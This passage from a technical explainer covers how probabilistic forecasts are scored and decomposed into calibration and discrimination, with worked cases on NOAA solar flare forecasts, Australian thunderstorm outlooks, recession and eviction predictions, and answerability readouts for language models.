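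A forecaster can also raise the expected AUC by misreporting probabilities. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (Byrne, 2015) gives an example with four occasions. The event happens on both of the first two with probability 1/2, only on the third with probability 7/16, and only on the fourth with probability 1/16. The true probabilities for the four occasions are therefore 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16. Ranking the occasions in that order gives an expected AUC of 31/48, but moving the third occasion to the top raises it to 33/48. This is because the third occasion's rank determines the whole AUC when it has the only event, whereas each event's rank determines only half of the AUC when there are two.

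Byrne calls the example contrived and proves that the true probabilities give the best expected AUC if forecasters know beforehand how many events there will be. Contestants knew this number in a contest on the platform Kaggle, where the organizers disclosed that exactly half of 8,960 outcomes were positive. The true probabilities also give the best expected AUC if the outcomes are independent. Neither condition holds for solar flares, because forecasters don't know the number of flares in advance and flares cluster in time. But the example needs very strong dependence between outcomes, so the practical danger may be small.

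Dimitriadis and colleagues conclude that AUC is unsuitable as an overall measure, and they prefer DSC under the Brier score as a measure of discrimination. DSC is in the same units as the mean score. It also meets Hand's objection, because the scoring rule fixes the weight of each threshold before anyone looks at the forecasts.

### NOAA's forecasts over 26 years

NOAA led other agencies in 2016 and 2017. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (Camporeale and Berger, 2025) tests instead whether NOAA beats simple baseline methods. In its 9,828-day record, M-class flares occurred on 20.6 percent of days and X-class flares on 2.6 percent. Flare activity follows the Sun's cycle of about 11 years, so a record this long is valuable.

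One baseline, persistence, predicts a flare tomorrow if there was one today. Climatology uses the flare frequency on past days with a similar sunspot number and run of flare-free days. Logistic regression and a simple classifier called naive Bayes use the same two inputs. Another baseline averages these methods. Camporeale and Berger conclude that NOAA's forecasts do not outperform the baselines.

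Their verdict rests on scores that first turn each probability into a yes or a no. With h hits, m misses and f false alarms, the critical success index (CSI) is h/(h + m + f), and F1 is 2h/(2h + m + f). Neither counts quiet days that the forecaster correctly called quiet. For M-class flares one day ahead, the results include:

| Forecast | Brier score | AUC | F1, threshold 0.5 | CSI, threshold 0.5 | CSI, chosen threshold |
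|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Average of baselines | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Persistence | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Climatology | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

NOAA has the best Brier score and the best AUC. The average of the baselines leads on F1 and CSI at a threshold of 0.5, by 0.01 each. F1 equals 2CSI/(1 + CSI), so the two scores always give the same ranking. In the last column, which uses a threshold chosen separately for each method, NOAA ties with the average. The CSI of logistic regression triples when the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.18, although the forecast probabilities stay the same.

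Camporeale and Berger discount the Brier score because it can be low for rare events even without skill. A forecaster who never predicts an X-class flare scores 0.026, close to the perfect 0. A low score therefore doesn't prove skill, but comparing scores can still be useful because all methods were evaluated on the same days. For M-class flares, a constant forecast of the base rate would score 0.163, against NOAA's 0.11. For X-class flares, the constant forecast would score 0.025, against NOAA's 0.02, but NOAA's score is rounded to two decimals, so little can be concluded from the difference.

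The published hit rates also allow a comparison at particular thresholds. Someone with a threshold just below 0.20 who followed NOAA's M-class forecasts would have had false alarms on about 22.5 percent of days and misses on 2.9 percent, for a mean elementary score of 0.14. With persistence, the score would have been 0.18. At a threshold of 0.5, the scores are 0.16 for NOAA and 0.18 for both persistence and the average of the baselines. NOAA's advantage is modest at 0.5 and larger for users who mind a miss more than a false alarm.

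Camporeale and Berger also infer that NOAA's forecasts are poorly calibrated from their best thresholds, meaning those that maximize the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. They argue that a well-calibrated forecast should have a best threshold near 0.5. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows that the inference does not hold for this measure.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives the value x on a share g of days, and the threshold drops just far enough to include those days. The hit rate rises by gx/r and the false alarm rate by g(1 − x)/(1 − r). The difference between the rates grows only if

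x/r > (1 − x)/(1 − r), which means x > r.

The best threshold for a calibrated forecast is therefore the base rate. For M-class flares the base rate was 20.6 percent and NOAA's best threshold was 20 percent, the closest value available in its steps of five percentage points. For X-class flares the base rate was 2.6 percent, and NOAA used the values 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent and upwards. The lowest of these above the base rate is 5 percent, which Camporeale and Berger found to be the best threshold. They take this as a sign that the X-class forecasts are "systematically under-confident".

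Their own reliability diagrams support the opposite conclusion. When NOAA gave high probabilities for X-class flares, especially above 20 percent, flares occurred less often than forecast, so these forecasts were overconfident. This is direct evidence of miscalibration, whatever the best threshold is. The one-day M-class forecasts were generally well calibrated, but the three-day forecasts were overconfident, with flares occurring only about 60 percent of the time when NOAA gave an 80 percent chance.

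The criticism is strongest for X-class flares that follow more than 30 days without one. At the 5 percent threshold, NOAA correctly warned of 56 of 66 such flares but also issued 1,257 false alarms, or about 22 per hit. Acting on the warnings was therefore better than never acting only for users who consider a miss more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. Spacewalk planners may well be among them, but the ten missed flares would also be a serious problem for them.

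### Thunderstorms in northern Australia

The users' thresholds are unknown in the flare studies, but the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's thunderstorm outlook for emergency services has two fixed thresholds. The outlook is "nil" below a 9.5 percent chance, "possible" from there to 29.5 percent, and "likely" above that. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) applies the triptych to forecasts from three of the Bureau's systems for the tropical waters north of Australia from December 2022 to February 2023. The event was at least one lightning strike within 10 kilometres of a grid point in a day.

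AutoFcst is automatic. Meteorologists edit it by hand to produce the Official forecast. CalTS-New is a research system with a revised statistical correction, which the Bureau later ran for the same summer. CalTS-New had the best Brier score at every lead time from one to seven days, with better calibration and discrimination. AutoFcst did no better than a constant forecast at any lead time. The meteorologists' edits brought the Official forecast roughly level with the constant one, mainly by improving calibration. The region was unusually difficult, since all three systems beat the constant forecast in eight other parts of Australia.

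In the one-day Murphy curves, the Official forecast matched or beat AutoFcst at most thresholds but was worse between 22 and 29 percent, with a spike in loss at 28 percent. Meteorologists editing the forecast had regularly capped the thunderstorm probability just below 30 percent to keep it consistent with an outlook of "possible". This helped users with thresholds of 30 percent or more but harmed those with thresholds just below. A separate rule raised the probability to at least 30 percent wherever the chance of rain exceeded 34 percent, which offset the cap's benefit at the 29.5 percent threshold. The Official forecast's improvement over AutoFcst was statistically significant at 9.5 percent but not at 29.5 percent.

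Loveday and colleagues matched the score to the outlook by adding the elementary scores at 9.5 and 29.5 percent with equal weight. CalTS-New still ranked first on this score, but AutoFcst scored marginally better than the Official forecast, reversing their order under the Brier score. The same score can evaluate the categorical outlooks that meteorologists issue. These outlooks scored clearly better than the categories derived from AutoFcst and from the Official forecast, and were indistinguishable from those derived from CalTS-New.

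Loveday and colleagues seem to read the reliability diagram backwards when they suggest that a user with a 40 percent threshold should act at an AutoFcst forecast of about 23 percent. AutoFcst generally overpredicted, so such a user should wait for a forecast above 40 percent.

Their case against CSI bears directly on the verdict about NOAA. Weather researchers often rank probability forecasts by the highest CSI that each reaches at any threshold. In a simulation, Loveday and colleagues compared the true probabilities with versions that halved them, doubled them or added random noise:

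| Simulated forecast | Highest CSI | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| Halved | 0.214 | 0.106 |
| Doubled | 0.214 | 0.125 |
| With noise | 0.178 | 0.108 |

Halving or doubling the forecast probabilities does not change their order, so the highest CSI stays the same. The measure is therefore usable for discrimination but misleading as an overall ranking. It ranks the noisy forecast last, although the doubled forecast has a worse Brier score.

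Fixing the threshold in advance creates a different problem because CSI is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster has a CSI of C and believes that the next event has probability p. A "yes" adds a hit with probability p and a false alarm with probability 1 − p. A "no" adds a miss with probability p and otherwise leaves CSI unchanged. "Yes" therefore gives a higher expected CSI exactly when p exceeds C/(1 + C). At NOAA's CSI of 0.40 for M-class flares, this break-even point is 0.29. On days when NOAA's forecasters believed the chance of a flare was between 30 and 45 percent, they could have raised their expected CSI by announcing 50 percent.

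## Recessions and evictions: few events, many forecasters and the limits of the score split

Every quarter, economists in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters estimate how likely US output is to fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* counts any quarter in which real GDP fell as a recession. Its main test covers 195 quarters between 1971 and 2019, of which about 31 were recession quarters, a base rate of 0.16.

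The consensus forecast, which is the average of the economists' probabilities, discriminates well for the current quarter and hardly at all a year ahead. Its calibration stays reasonable at every horizon because the forecasts bunch together, roughly around the base rate, as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster who knows little about next year should give a probability close to the base rate.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also compare the consensus with a single economist, forecaster 65, the survey's second most frequent respondent. The comparison uses the 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006 for which this economist's forecasts exist. Output fell in 14 of them, so always forecasting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.177.

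| Quarters ahead | Forecaster | Brier score | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consensus | 0.118 | 0.045 | 0.104 |
| 1 | Forecaster 65 | 0.143 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| 2 | Consensus | 0.144 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| 2 | Forecaster 65 | 0.207 | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| 4 | Consensus | 0.177 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 4 | Forecaster 65 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.001 |

One quarter ahead, the consensus is worse calibrated than forecaster 65 but has a better overall score because it discriminates about twice as well. Averaging may explain both differences. The economists know different things, so their average draws on more information than any one of them has. But Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, point out that an average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated. Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.5 and two calibrated economists, working from independent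 evidence, both say 0.8. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, but the average forecast is still 0.8.

Two quarters ahead, forecaster 65 already does worse than the constant forecast. Four quarters ahead, the consensus only equals it.

### Evictions and the MCB–DSC plot

The MCB–DSC plot shows miscalibration on the horizontal axis and discrimination on the vertical axis. The constant forecast of the base rate lies at the origin. Since the mean score equals MCB − DSC + UNC, all points on a line of slope one have the same mean score. Points on the diagonal through the origin have the same mean score as the constant forecast, and a point's height above the diagonal is the forecaster's advantage over it.

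One quarter ahead, the consensus would be at (0.045, 0.104), 0.059 above the diagonal, and forecaster 65 would be at (0.019, 0.053), 0.034 above it. Four quarters ahead, the consensus would be on the diagonal and forecaster 65 would be 0.035 below it. Recalibration moves a point left to the vertical axis, so the forecast with the highest point has the most potential.

The plot is most useful for large contests such as the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams used a rich survey dataset to predict life outcomes for children and their families. Two of the questions were whether a family would be evicted for not paying the rent or mortgage and whether the child's main caregiver would take part in job training. The 160 teams with valid entries competed against nine benchmark forecasts that the organisers built with common statistical and machine learning methods. Of the 1,103 families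 in the test set, about 65, or 5.9 percent, were evicted, and 24.6 percent of the caregivers took part in job training.

The organisers, Salganik and colleagues, concluded that the best predictions in the challenge were "only slightly better than those from a simple benchmark model". The MCB–DSC plots support this conclusion about overall performance. No team beat the benchmarks on job training. On eviction, many teams narrowly beat both the benchmarks and the constant forecast under the Brier and logarithmic scores.

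The eviction plot also shows why the margin was so small. The benchmarks cluster near the origin, so they were well calibrated but barely distinguished families at risk from the rest. Leading teams discriminated better but lost part of that advantage through poorer calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore state that recalibrated versions of three leading teams' forecasts are "bound to outperform the benchmarks by notable margins".

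A recalibrated forecast is certain to beat a benchmark with lower DSC on the 1,103 test families, because its mean score is UNC − DSC and the benchmark's can be no better than UNC minus its own DSC. That win is not guaranteed on new families. Dimitriadis and colleagues chose the three teams for having the best Brier score or the highest DSC on the test families, and the best of 160 entries probably did well partly by luck. The recalibration was also fitted to the same outcomes used to score it.

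### Recalibrating and scoring on the same outcomes

The PAV algorithm can give a positive DSC to a forecaster with no information. Suppose an event has the same probability p on two independent occasions, and such a forecaster gives two different values. With probability p(1 − p), the event happens only on the occasion with the higher forecast. PAV then returns the outcomes themselves, which score a perfect 0, while the constant forecast scores 0.25, so DSC is 0.25. In all other cases PAV returns the base rate and DSC is zero. The expected DSC is therefore p(1 − p)/4.

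For n independent occasions with n different uninformative forecasts, the expected DSC under the Brier score is

p(1 − p) × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n.

MCB rises by the same amount, because both components subtract the same recalibrated score. The mean score does not change. On new outcomes, the recalibration is expected to worsen the score by as much as it appeared to improve it, because it has fitted only noise.

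With 61 quarters and a base rate of 0.23, the formula gives 0.011, more than half of the consensus's 0.018 four quarters ahead, so the consensus may have had almost no real discrimination at that horizon. With the 1,103 families it gives only 0.0003, but differences in the eviction contest are small too. The constant forecast scores 0.056, and giving one evicted family a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.06 improves the mean score by 0.0004. Informative forecasts can also overfit by more than uninformative ones, because PAV tends to keep more separate bins for them. The leading teams' recalibrated forecasts may well beat the benchmarks on new families, but "bound to" is too strong. A fair test would learn the recalibration from some families and score it on others, although half the test set contains only about 33 evictions.

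Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, measured the bias on 100,000 simulated insurance policies, for which the true recalibration was known. The outcomes were amounts of money rather than yes-or-no events. With the true recalibration, the miscalibration of a set of premiums was 1.227 thousandths. With isotonic regression, the method that PAV carries out, subtracting the recalibrated score from the original one, as CORP does, gave 1.259. This estimate was too high because the same data were used for fitting and scoring. An alternative estimate, which measures the distance between each premium and its recalibrated value without using the outcomes again, gave 0.993, which is 19 percent too low. The true value lay between the two estimates, but Wüthrich leaves open whether it generally does.

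The gap can be much wider in a small sample. For the eight invented forecasts in the earlier diagrams, the difference in Brier scores gives an MCB of 0.054, while the mean squared distance between the original and recalibrated forecasts is 0.017.

### Bands for chance variation

A consistency band shows how far a calibrated forecaster's reliability curve could stray from the diagonal by chance. The analyst keeps the forecasts, simulates outcomes in which each event happens with its stated probability, and draws the reliability curve for those outcomes. The analyst repeats this many times, and the band marks the range of 90 percent of the simulated curves. Since PAV also overfits the simulated outcomes, the band partly accounts for overfitting.

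A confidence band shows how uncertain an estimated curve is, and it can accompany any of the three diagrams. In the basic version, the analyst randomly draws as many pairs of forecast and outcome as the record contains, with replacement, and recomputes the curve. Repeating this many times gives a range for each point on the curve. For Murphy and reliability curves, a 90 percent band has that coverage at each threshold or forecast value separately, so the chance that the true curve leaves the band somewhere is higher than 10 percent.

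Both methods treat the occasions as independent, but quarters are not. Recessions often last several quarters, and year-ahead forecasts for neighbouring quarters miss many of the same surprises. If the correlation between forecast errors were 0.5 for neighbouring quarters and halved with each further quarter, an average over 195 quarters would be about as uncertain as an average over 65 independent ones. Bands that ignore this dependence are too narrow. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* acknowledges that its consistency bands for two and four quarters ahead are not formally valid and provide only qualitative guidance, and it leaves consistency bands for dependent data to future work. For confidence bands, analysts can resample blocks of consecutive quarters, which preserves much of the dependence. The paper warns, however, that bootstrapping MCB needs care because of its bias in finite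 samples.

### A straight line instead of steps

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) addresses both overfitting and dependence by recalibrating with a straight line, a + bx, instead of the PAV steps, choosing a and b to minimize the mean score. The line has a = 0 and b = 1 for a calibrated forecast, and b = 0 for a forecast without discrimination. MCB and DSC still cannot be negative, because a line can reproduce both the original forecasts and a constant one. A logistic curve does not guarantee this, because it generally cannot reproduce the original forecasts.

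For the eight invented forecasts, the best line under the Brier score is 0.083 + 0.833x. It changes the split considerably:

| Recalibration | Mean Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV steps | 0.200 | 0.054 | 0.104 | 0.250 |
| Straight line | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.250 |

The line has only two numbers to estimate, so it fits chance patterns less closely. It is also simple enough that Dimitriadis and Puke could derive tests of whether two forecasters have equal MCB or equal DSC, allowing for dependence over time. The estimates follow a different distribution when the true MCB or DSC is zero, so the tests cover both cases, which makes them conservative. In simulations of 500 periods with forecasts of a mean, the tests rejected true hypotheses no more often than they should. When two forecasters differed in only one component, they detected the difference more often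 than the standard Diebold–Mariano test, which compares mean scores.

Dimitriadis and Puke applied the tests to forecasts of US consumer price inflation over the coming year. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the Michigan Survey of Consumers over 154 quarters from 1982 to 2020. The split works the same way for these numerical forecasts as it does for probabilities. The professionals had a lower mean squared error, but neither this difference (p = 0.284) nor the difference in calibration was significant. The professionals' discrimination was significantly better (p = 0.037), and Dimitriadis and Puke could not rule out that the consumers' forecasts had none.

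Professionals plausibly know more about inflation than consumers do. But the evidence is only moderately strong, because a simple correction for three tests, one of the score and one of each of its two components, would raise the p-value from 0.037 to about 0.11. The sample also ends before the high inflation that followed the COVID-19 pandemic.

A straight line can miss nonlinear miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster says 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the event then happens 30, 30 and 90 percent of the time. The best-fitting straight line through these frequencies is the diagonal, so the linear MCB is zero. The true MCB under the Brier score is 0.02, which PAV would recover in a long record. Adding powers of the forecast to the regression can capture such nonlinearity, but each power adds a coefficient to estimate. Dimitriadis and Puke found no sign of nonlinearity in their own applications.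 For probability forecasts, a steep line can also produce values below 0 or above 1.

### When event frequencies fall as forecasts rise

PAV can also mislead because it assumes that events never become rarer as the forecast rises. Suppose the same three forecasts, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, precede events 50, 20 and 80 percent of the time. The classical split uses these frequencies directly and gives an MCB of 0.06 and a DSC of 0.06. PAV pools the two lower groups at 35 percent, and both components fall to 0.045. A user who knew the true frequencies could lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.19, but PAV recalibration only lowers it to 0.205. CORP thus counts part of the miscalibration as weak discrimination, and the forecaster might look for better information when relabelling the existing forecasts would be enough.

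In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) extend the score split to tasks in which each case can have several labels. They state it both for unrestricted event frequencies and for isotonic regression.

One argument for the assumption is that people normally act on the highest forecasts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that if recalibration never reverses the order of two forecasts, every rule for acting above a threshold after recalibration matches such a rule before it. Swapping 0.2 and 0.5 would change which cases users act on, so it amounts to issuing a different forecast rather than reinterpreting the original. Another argument is that an unrestricted curve would show many reversals that are only noise, especially with 14 recessions or 65 evictions.

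Genuine reversals are most likely where an outside rule distorts the forecast probabilities. The Australian meteorologists who capped thunderstorm probabilities just below 30 percent may have given some dangerous days lower probabilities than less dangerous ones. If there are enough cases at each forecast value, plotting the raw event frequencies next to the PAV curve would reveal such reversals.

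### Can a language model's passage answer the question?

A language model that answers questions from a supplied passage should decline when the passage does not contain the answer. An answerability readout is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the passage contains the answer. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the classifier's unanswerable training examples need to include real passages. They trained one version with those passages and another with the passages deleted, then calibrated both on the same labelled examples with real passages.

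On 1,312 new questions from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset, half of them answerable, training with passages gave better results for both language models tested. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Brier score was 0.088 with passages and 0.106 without, and the AUC was 0.947 against 0.923. In the CORP split, most of the difference in Brier score comes from discrimination, with a DSC of 0.167 against 0.152, while MCB differed by only 0.002. Deleting the passages therefore deprived the readout of information that later calibration could not restore. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the difference in DSC, since an uninformative forecast would have an expected DSC of only about 0.001 on this many independent cases.

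Zhang and colleagues use the split only to describe the results, not to correct predictions, because the PAV curve is fitted to the test labels. They caution that the advantage depends on the classifier and the model layer it reads, and some combinations favoured deleting the passages. On a second dataset, RepLiQA, a classifier given only the number of words in the question and passage achieved higher balanced accuracy than the readouts. A good score there is therefore weak evidence that a readout detects whether a passage supports an answer.

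Zhang and colleagues also used the readouts to decide which of the model's answers to keep. With the version trained with passages, which had better probabilities, they kept more correct answers than with the version trained without passages, but also more answers to unanswerable questions.
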